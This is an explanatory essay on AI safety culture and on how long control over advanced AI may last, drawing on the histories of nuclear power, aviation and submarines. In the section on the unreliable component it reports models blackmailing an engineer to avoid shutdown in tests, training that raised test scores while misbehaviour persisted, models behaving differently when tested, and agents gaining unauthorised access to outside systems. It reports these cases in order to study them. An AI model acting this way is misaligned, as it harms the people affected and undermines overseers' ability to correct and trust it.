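# Building a safety culture in AI companies and governments while advanced AI can still be controlled

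## What a safety culture is, and why it matters while alignment is unsolved

Safety culture is the set of shared habits, beliefs and incentives that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with speed or profit. The term originated in the nuclear power industry and later spread to aviation, medicine and the chemical industry, and more recently to artificial intelligence. In AI, it mainly concerns frontier developers (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the limit of current capability) and the governments that oversee them.

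Safety culture attracts interest because developers know how to make AI models more capable, but nobody has a method that guarantees a very capable model will do what its developers and users intend. Until someone finds one, safety depends a good deal on ordinary conduct, such as whether an engineer who notices something odd in a log mentions it and whether a manager will delay a release to investigate.

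### From Chernobyl to a definition

In April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test for which the operators had disabled several safety systems. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its report on the accident later that year. People in the industry began using the phrase before anyone had defined it. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4, INSAG acknowledged that there was no consensus on its meaning and defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear safety issues overriding priority and the attention their significance warrants.

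INSAG divided safety culture into two parts. Managers supply a framework of money, clear lines of responsibility, an internal safety unit that reports to senior people, and pay that does not reward output at the expense of safety. Staff supply the response, which begins with a "questioning attitude". Before starting a task, a worker asks what could go wrong, what the consequences would be and whether she needs help. INSAG's definition also covers governments. Legislators set the national basis for safety, and regulators need enough staff, funding and power to do their work without interference.

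A safety culture takes more than good rules. INSAG's members expected that anyone in the industry who read their list would reply "But this is what we do already", and they wrote much of the document to answer that objection. They argued that sound procedures are not enough if people carry them out mechanically, as when a technician ticks a valve off a checklist without looking at it. Since nobody can observe attitudes directly, INSAG proposed looking for visible signs of them, above all when safety conflicts with other goals. Examples include whether staff follow the procedure when they know a quicker way, and what a manager tells employees who are worried that a safety check is delaying the restart of the plant.

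AI companies have so far written more about dangerous capabilities than about culture. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that states which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve providers, and eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Google DeepMind scored 10% and Anthropic 50%. These grades cover only the documents, and a company's habits could be better or worse than its framework describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends that outside auditors look beyond whether policies exist and check whether a company searches for hidden faults before they cause an incident. It borrows a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" cultures, marked by blame and denial, through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive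 ones to "generative" cultures at the top.

### What the habits look like at work

The British psychologist James Reason broke safety culture into parts that a manager could work on. In *Achieving a safe culture*, he argued that a safe culture is an informed one, in which the people in charge know the actual condition of the system they run. They can only know it if staff tell them, and staff will only tell them if they expect fair treatment. Reason's scheme has four components: a reporting culture, a just culture, a flexible culture and a learning culture. According to the US National Academies, it has shaped how the Federal Aviation Administration thinks about safety both in the airlines and in itself.

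An engineer at a frontier developer might discover that she left a test environment connected to the internet overnight, but that nothing happened. In a reporting culture, she would file a report anyway, because the company can learn from a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In a just culture, her manager would thank her and treat the lapse as a slip, but would be right to discipline her if she had left the connection open on purpose to save time and hidden it. Flight Safety Australia's *Making excellence possible* describes a just culture as an atmosphere of trust in which people are rewarded for providing safety information and the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is clear. INSAG had also warned against sanctions that lead people to conceal their errors.

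Suppose that a month later an AI agent under test starts probing a stranger's server at two in the morning. The junior engineer on call understands the system better than any executive does, so he stops the run himself and explains afterwards. Reason called this flexibility, meaning that in an emergency authority passes to whoever has the relevant expertise, then passes back when the emergency is over. Learning comes last and is easy to skip. The team changes the default so that every new test environment starts without a connection, and some weeks later somebody checks that colleagues have not been undoing the change.

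Other researchers came at the subject from organisations that ought to have had more accidents than they did. In the 1980s Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, and called them high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the findings into five traits in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Each is easy to picture inside an AI company:

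- **Preoccupation with failure.** A tester whose model has just passed every safety test spends the afternoon listing what the tests could not have caught.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** A researcher declines to file a strange transcript under "known bug" and reads fifty more before deciding what it is.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** The head of safety sits with the people running a training job and reads the raw logs, instead of waiting for the weekly summary.
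- **Commitment to resilience.** An infrastructure engineer rehearses withdrawing a released model and restoring the previous one, and times how long it takes.
- **Deference to expertise.** A product director lets a staff biologist, several grades below her, decide whether a model's answers about viruses are too dangerous to release.

The Berkeley group picked organisations with good records and then described them, so its research shows what reliable organisations look like but not whether copying their traits would make another organisation reliable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this research to AI systems and notes that organisations can sometimes maintain strong safety performance with technical components they know to be unreliable, so long as people actively manage the weaknesses. It also warns against treating culture as a part that a company can install. Culture affects which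 safety actions people think of and regard as legitimate, but somebody still has to carry them out.

### The unreliable component

An AI model is a component of this kind. The missing fix is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment is unsolved in that no known method guarantees this for very capable systems, though today's models can still behave well most of the time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

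Some of the clearest evidence from 2026 comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attempt to stop Claude, Anthropic's own model, from taking drastic measures in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes did this. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very like those in the test, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to about 3%, and roughly tripling the number of these examples brought it to about 1%.

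The researchers generated conversations in which a human user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. These conversations did not resemble the test at all, but what the model learned from them carried over best to new situations. Training on them matched the best result on the test with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories of AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

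Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This is a bad result for a safety team because the test no longer reveals a problem that is still there. Kutasov and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why their better methods work, that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action, and that the alignment of superintelligent models remains unsolved.

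In December 2026, Lindsey gave a less encouraging general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Lindsey reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, because some training carries over, but nobody can yet reliably predict which training will. Meanwhile, one of the main ways of catching the failures is getting weaker. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an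 earlier model.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) offers more hopeful evidence. Claude worked by itself on ten categories of alignment failure, searching the literature and training models, and for all ten it found fixes that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. If AI can make such fixes, alignment research might keep pace with capability. But better scores on known benchmarks are the kind of evidence that was misleading for Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

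Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains why alignment is so hard to demonstrate. Most AI research has to show that a system can do something, whereas alignment research has to show that a system will not do something under any conditions it might meet, and no finite set of tests can cover them all. Outside checking would help, but in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This result is only indicative, because one person coded the papers. Navaie also points out that a capable model may behave well because it is being tested, a problem that high-reliability organisations have mostly not faced. An aircraft carrier's arresting cable cannot recognise an inspection and behave differently during it, so safety habits developed around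 such equipment may need changing before they suit AI.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a separate one during British government testing, to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A well-aligned model would have left the outside systems alone even with the connection open, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model is well aligned. Until someone can, developers have to rely more on habits such as checking a test environment's connections, which could have contained even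 a badly aligned model.

### Control, and the time left to use it

People who write about AI use "control" for two different abilities: the practical ability to correct, stop or replace an AI system, and the ability to set and enforce rules for the people and companies that build AI systems. Either can exist without the other. A company might be able to shut down its system but choose not to because a competitor is only a month behind, while no regulator has the power to force it. Or a government might have full legal power over a company whose engineers no longer know what their models are doing. Careful habits inside companies mostly protect control over the systems, while control over the builders depends more on legislators and regulators, which is one reason INSAG's inclusion of governments suits AI so well.

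The window is the time left before control stops being feasible. It may close gradually, and it could close for one kind of control before the other. Estimates of its length vary widely.

Safety habits take time to form. Reason (1997) wrote that a safety culture "emerges gradually" from the persistent use of practical measures, as a form of collective learning, and does not appear ready-made after a near disaster. In other industries, good habits have also decayed as staff came to accept warning signs as normal because nothing bad had followed yet. AI companies start at a disadvantage because their engineers get few reminders in their daily work of what safety checks are for. The worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, and they would fall largely on people outside the company, whereas a pilot who skips a check is also at risk.

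Slowing AI development could give careful habits more time to form in AI companies and governments while advanced AI can still be controlled, but this depends on what is slowed. The delay could be a pause, which temporarily halts some or all training, testing or release of models, or pacing, which deliberately slows the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. Suppose that a new reporting system needs two years to change what engineers do, but advanced AI will remain controllable for only eighteen months. A one-year delay would leave enough time if it also postponed the loss of control by a year. But if companies spend that year training stronger models in private and postpone only their release, control may still be lost after eighteen months, six months before the reporting system takes effect.

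## How long safety norms took to form in other dangerous industries

The two-year figure in that example was invented. Records from three American cases are good enough to estimate real start-up lags, meaning the time between introducing a safety measure and when it changes what people do. The cases come from nuclear power, aviation and the Navy's submarine fleet, and all three began with an accident.

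### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Faced with instruments that partly contradicted one another, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential inquiry told the industry to dramatically change its attitude to safety and to set and police its own standards. In December 1979, two months after the inquiry's report, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

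The utilities therefore had INPO in place within nine months, but its staff took a few more years to work out what to inspect and how. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the mature system in 2011, while looking for a model for the oil industry. A team of about twenty people inspected each site every two years. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including two weeks at the plant. About a third of the team were permanent INPO staff. The rest were on loan from utilities, some for up to two years and some for a single inspection, so they could take what they learned back to their own plants.

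Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and read out a grade for every site, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. The industry's insurer also looked at the grades and charged well-run plants lower premiums.

These pressures took years to become credible. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. In 1988 several of the owner's top executives lost their jobs. According to the National Commission, the rest of the industry then understood that INPO, founded more than eight years earlier, had real power.

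The best measure of results is the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns. A reactor shuts itself down when its operation goes out of balance, so the count roughly shows how often something went wrong. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998), a trade association's account, gives 7.3 shutdowns per plant for 1980 and almost none for 1997. Over the same period, the rate of industrial accidents fell by nearly 80%, and workers' collective radiation exposure fell by 70% or more. The NRC's *Performance Indicators for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (1989) dates a general improvement to 1984 and 1985 and suggests that it may have been levelling off by 1989. The numbers thus took about five years to improve clearly. The workers at Peach Bottom were sleeping on the job while the industry averages improved, which shows that an average can be a poor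 guide to the worst plant.

INPO was not solely responsible for the gains. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) attributes them partly to the regulator's own changes, such as stationing at least two inspectors permanently at each site and requiring immediate notice of serious events. The two bodies sometimes disagreed on method. In 1989 INPO wrote to the NRC objecting to its use of performance indicators to compare plants and put pressure on utilities. Owners also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because a reactor that seldom shuts down unexpectedly sells more electricity. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, shows that the typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and 91% about thirty years after INPO's founding.

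### A reporting system that pilots would trust

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's pilots.

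The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a national reporting programme in April 1975 and promised to waive certain penalties for its users. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. One asked whether the FAA thought pilots were "stupid enough to cooperate", and the agency's deputy administrator later compared the programme to putting a fox in charge of chickens. It drew about 1,500 serious reports in its first year, according to the agency's staff magazine (FAA, 1976).

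The FAA then gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. NASA staff removed the part of each form that carried the pilot's name, stamped it and mailed it back. If the FAA later learned of the mistake from someone else, the pilot could show the stamped slip, and the FAA would usually drop the matter. This protection did not cover crimes, accidents or reckless conduct.

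The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, almost as many as the FAA had received in a year. More than 99% of the relevant reports included the reporter's identity. NASA sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, and by mid-August the FAA and others had fixed, were fixing or had promised to fix 70 of them, although work on 19 had begun before the alert arrived. The pilots and the kinds of mistake were much the same as the year before. The main difference was that reports now went to NASA instead of the FAA.

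Wider use took much longer. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts early intake at about 400 reports a month, roughly half what NASA had expected. Intake had reached 32,000 reports a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and exceeded 100,000 a year by 2023.

The system's effect on accidents is harder to establish. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts distracting talk during critical phases of flight, but acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented can't be known. NASA's *ASRS* also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. An increase in reports may reflect more trust in the system, more flights or more danger.

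A fall in the number of reports is just as ambiguous. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) describes a similar voluntary programme in the US Air Force, where reports were on course to drop from 688 in fiscal year 2024 to about 543 the next year. Crews may have been making fewer mistakes or losing the habit of reporting them.

### The Navy's submarines after the Thresher

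The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. Investigators believe a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During the submarine's last shipyard stay, inspectors had used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on the understanding that the testing must not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests that the submarine went to sea with more than 400 bad joints.

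After the USS Thresher sank in April 1963, the Navy immediately limited the depth of all its submarines. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the Navy created the SUBSAFE programme that June, less than two months after the sinking, and issued the certification rules in December. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Workers must sign a record of what they did and tested on each part, and the Navy will not certify the vessel without that record, even if the work was good. The officer responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office audits the result. Every year, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

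The Navy issued rules within eight months, but reliable practice took longer. It changed the certification criterion 37 times over the next eleven years before collecting everything in a manual in 1974. *SUBSAFE* (Lloyd, 2006) recounts that in 1969 the Navy considered keeping the USS Queenfish at sea for an extra year before its overhaul. Surprisingly poor test and inspection results showed that the programme's controls were too weak, so the Navy added regular inspections of submarines in service.

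The programme also did not cover every submarine. The USS Scorpion was at sea without SUBSAFE certification when it sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, five years after the Thresher. *Unsafe at any AUC* treats the Scorpion as part of the programme and blames an overhaul that the Navy cut short to return it to service. But Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss, and the Navy's NAVSEA gives the cause as unknown.

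SUBSAFE's supporters usually point out that the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and has never lost a certified one. This comparison overstates the programme's effect, because Lloyd's list shows only three losses after 1945, or about one every six years. If losses happened at random at that rate, the chance of having none in *t* years would be e^(−t/6), which is 43% after five years and falls to 5% only after eighteen. A clean record would therefore have been very weak evidence that the programme worked until about 1981. The evidence was stronger by 2003, since the Navy had lost one submarine in forty years, an uncertified one, when the post-war rate predicted six or seven losses. However, submarine design had also improved. Because it takes a very long time to judge a safety programme by the absence of disasters, an AI company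 would need to count smaller, more frequent events.

### What surveys and trials add

Case histories cannot isolate the effect of culture, because each accident also brought new equipment, rules and money. Industrial psychologists have tried to isolate it by measuring safety climate, meaning how much staff currently believe their workplace values safety, and comparing the answers with accident records. *Workplace Safety* (Christian et al., 2009) combined results from ninety studies. When researchers averaged the answers of a whole work group, a better climate went with fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of about −0.39. For an individual's own perception, the correlation was only about −0.14. Squaring these numbers gives the share of the variation in accidents that goes with climate, roughly 15% and 2%. The gap fits the idea that a safety culture belongs to a group, though some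 of it may arise because averaging removes noise from the answers.

Part of the correlation between safety climate and injuries probably exists because injuries worsen the climate. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries, presumably because people who have seen a colleague hurt have less faith in their employer's commitment to safety. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period.

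Hospitals have come closer to running experiments. In *Promoting a Culture of Safety as a Patient Safety Strategy*, Weaver and colleagues (2013) reviewed 33 studies of measures such as team training and regular ward visits by executives. Of these, 29 reported some improvement in culture or patients' outcomes, but most only compared a hospital before and after the change, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. Benning and colleagues (2011) used a comparison group, matching nine hospitals in a large English programme with nine outside it. Several aspects of care improved, but equally in both groups. The only significant difference in the staff survey was in organisational climate, where the change favoured the hospitals outside the programme by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

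The English programme lasted less than two years, so it may have ended before habits could change. But an AI company whose staff survey scores improve after a year of safety training should be cautious about crediting the training.

### How good norms wear away

Safety norms can also decay, sometimes as quickly as they form. In her study of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of warning signs and broken rules the "normalization of deviance".

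The shuttle's booster rockets used rubber O-rings to seal in hot gas. Engineers found erosion on one after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and recorded more cases in later years. Because every shuttle returned safely, managers began to treat the erosion as evidence that the seals could tolerate some damage. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching in freezing weather. By then the burden of proof had wrongly shifted from their managers to them, and they had to show that the launch was unsafe. The next day, less than five years after engineers first found erosion, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

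At Boeing, the pressure came from Airbus, which had announced a more efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to its existing 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Engineers first designed MCAS for rare situations, then gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to push down the noses of two of the new 737 MAX aircraft, and both crashed.

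The FAA should have been a check on this, but Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf did much of the safety analysis themselves, and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers. In 2011 the National Commission had praised a similar arrangement, in which aircraft manufacturers' engineers approve technical data for the FAA, as a good example of industry and government sharing experts. It probably was one for many years, but this kind of decline in oversight can be very hard to see from outside, even for people studying safety.

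Discipline in SUBSAFE also slipped, but the Navy caught the problem. In 1984 naval commanders ordered a full review, and over the next two years auditors and a panel of senior engineers found complacency "fostered by past success". Staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up an independent safety office in 1985, more than twenty years after the programme began.

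Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September, argue that AI developers are open to the same process. They identify four mechanisms behind it:

- **Production pressure.** Competition makes a safety test that might delay a release look like an obstacle, so the people urging caution have to win the argument.
- **False assurance from past success.** When a model passes its tests and nothing goes wrong after release, the developer counts this as evidence for both the model and the tests.
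- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers and product managers work in separate groups, and a worrying finding may never reach the person who decides on the release.
- **Weakening of independent oversight.** Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft.

All of this is plausible, but it has not yet been shown for AI companies. Barkett and colleagues chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. All three ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations drift and then recover, as the submarine programme did. Barkett and colleagues also concede that their evidence, such as the resignations of safety researchers and repeated revisions of safety frameworks, would look much the same if companies were learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that revisions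 should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen the thresholds for action if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and loosen the language if they are drifting. Someone could make this comparison now, because the old and new versions of the frameworks are public.

### Does the history transfer to AI?

In some respects AI companies should be able to change faster. INPO had to win over 68 plants in 1980, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. An engineer who changes a default setting in a shared test environment can change what hundreds of colleagues do the next morning. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

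The differences that point the other way are larger. Nuclear operators had several unplanned shutdowns per plant each year to learn from, and each was easy to recognise. AI failures are also frequent, but many are hard to distinguish from normal work. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the most consequential AI failures are plausible enough for organisations to absorb into their routines, and that they also weaken people's ability to notice the next error. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't estimate how common such failures are. Some AI failures are unmistakable, such as when OpenAI's test agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

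AI also changes much faster than submarines or nuclear plants. The submarine manual of 1974 was still the basis of SUBSAFE in 2003, and INPO could inspect a plant every two years because plants changed little between visits. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that time, and a habit formed around one model may not suit the next. For example, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble may not work with later models, though checking a test environment's connections still should.

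In each case, a disaster or near miss came first. It made the danger impossible to dispute and gave managers a reason to accept the cost of change. A disaster somewhere else may not be enough. After the Piper Alpha oil rig explosion in the North Sea in the late 1980s, Britain required operators to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an installation is safe enough to run. Many of the same companies drilled in the Gulf of Mexico and already knew how to work more safely, but their trade association there resisted a similar requirement for years. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. The US government imposed such a requirement only in September 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster and almost two decades after Britain did.

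David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, argued in a 2023 preprint that AI companies must therefore build a safety culture deliberately rather than wait for an accident to motivate them. He thinks audits and standards achieve little without one, because people who do not care about safety will treat them as box-ticking. He lists several obstacles besides the lack of everyday reminders. People in AI disagree about the main risks. The field took its openness from academia and its emphasis on speed from start-ups, and a culture is hard to change once it is established. Checklists and drills built safety habits in other industries, but they suit known, present dangers better than the future ones that most worry AI researchers. Manheim suggests that companies could instead routinely look for new risks, for example by having staff attack the company's own models to find weaknesses.

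*Unsafe at any AUC*, however, warns that a company cannot simply install a culture. A company may tell a junior employee that she can halt a dangerous test, but the halt will last only if senior managers decided beforehand to accept the loss. Appointing an official sceptic has similar limits. In experiments on team decisions, a person assigned to play devil's advocate usually had little effect when colleagues knew the disagreement was only a role.

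These positions differ less than they seem to. INPO's founders created inspections, grades and consequences rather than installing a culture, and attitudes changed over the next several years. A company can likewise choose its structures but still have to wait for habits to form. The essay *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* warns that staff learn to tune out rules that seem senseless, so a company that chooses badly, adding restrictions merely to look careful, may teach its engineers to ignore the ones that matter.

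### How long to allow

How soon a safety measure starts to work depends mostly on what has to change. An order from the top takes effect almost at once, as the Navy's depth limit did. An incident reporting system needs the trust of the people who use it, and aviation took fifteen months to build that trust, from the FAA's first attempt at a system to the end of NASA's first quarter running one. The things staff do without being told change most slowly, and the nuclear industry took about five years to show clear gains.

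| What has to change | Lag in the historical cases | Reasonable allowance for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that managers can enforce, such as a limit or a stop rule | Immediate for the depth limit; eight months for SUBSAFE's certification rules | Days to eight months |
| A reporting line that staff must trust | Three months under NASA; fifteen counting the FAA's attempt | Three to eighteen months |
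| What staff do unprompted | About five years for nuclear averages to improve; more than eight for INPO to establish its authority | Three to ten years |

The allowances for AI are judgements, and the last is the least certain. The three-year figure is based on the assumption that a few well-informed companies can move faster than the nuclear industry did, with serious incidents in 2026 creating some of the urgency that Three Mile Island did. The ten-year figure allows for slow companies, rapid changes in the technology and the absence of a disaster that everyone recognises as one. All three cases are successes, and programmes that changed nothing would have left fewer records, so the true range probably extends further at the slow end than at the fast end.

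## How control over AI could slip away, and how fast

Careful habits could take three to ten years to form in AI companies. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly people are losing the ability to correct AI systems and to govern the companies that build them. Nobody can measure this loss directly. It could happen through four processes that run at different speeds: AI systems may become too capable for people to check, dangerous capabilities may spread to more people, institutions may come to depend on AI, and the chances to change course may run out before anything has visibly gone wrong.

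### Capability outruns checking

Developers control a model partly by understanding what it does. They test it, read samples of its work and investigate anything odd, all of which takes time. Models become more capable mainly through more computing power and better training methods, which don't depend on this understanding. If models' abilities grow faster than people's ability to check their work, people end up approving work they cannot judge.

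Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As of September 2026, it found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The rate for other models was 6 points a year. About nine points separate GPT-5, released in August 2025, from GPT-5.5, released the following April. The record was 162 in June 2026, and on November 11 Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174.

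According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that a model can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person twelve hours.

No comparable index measures how well people can check AI's work, but code review gives some idea. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity, but someone still has to review all that code. A Google employee told 404 Media that human review had become one of the bottlenecks, and the outlet says that nobody understands AI-generated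 code because nobody wrote it.

A bottleneck at human review is frustrating, but it means people are still checking the work. A company starts to lose control when it removes the bottleneck by reviewing less. Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed code change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is useful, but it would have missed the other two thirds, and a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes.

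Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could make the gap grow much faster. Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model, and each new model cuts the time needed for the following one by 20%. The second model then takes 4.8 months, the third 3.8, the fourth 3.1 and the fifth 2.5. If a thorough safety test takes three months, the fifth model arrives before the company has finished testing the fourth. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever development speeds up and safety testing does not. Chip shortages or slow experiments could stop the acceleration at any point.

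Pausing training would largely stop this process and let checking catch up, but pausing only releases would not. Capability would still rise slowly during a training pause, because engineers keep finding better ways to use existing models.

### Dangerous capability spreads

A capability that only three companies have today may be available to thousands of people next year. Capabilities spread as training gets cheaper, researchers change jobs or publish their methods, and companies train their models on a rival's outputs. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. After that, nobody can recall the model, and regulators who could inspect a handful of companies can't inspect every computer with a copy.

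The usual measure of this process is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The entries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May entry also put the gap at eight points on the index, which would take about seven months to close at the usual 14 points a year, so the estimated lag depends on the method. For cyber capabilities alone, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers cannot easily train on private questions, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

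Even the longest of these lags is less than a year, and the models that arrive after it are capable enough to do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

Estimates of how fast costs fall are older and vary more. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. That August, it found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Scores on the index suggest that this was still roughly true in April 2026, when Alibaba's small Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145, the same as the version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro released at the end of March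 2025.

Prices also differ widely between models of similar ability. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared two OpenAI models on the publisher's own index. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 points at $3.26 a task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 at about 74 cents. These prices for using a model are a poor guide to the cost of training one, which matters more for how many companies or governments could build their own.

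A pause by the leading companies would not stop AI capabilities from spreading. At their present pace, developers a few months behind would reach the paused frontier within a year, though they might slow down because some of their progress comes from copying the leaders. A pause would limit what can spread, because capabilities that don't exist can't leak, but only if everyone near the frontier took part, including rivals in China.

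### Dependence on AI grows

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma with any new technology. Early on, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies the dilemma to AI. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation, but fears governments are at least a year behind, because Congress can take several years to act.

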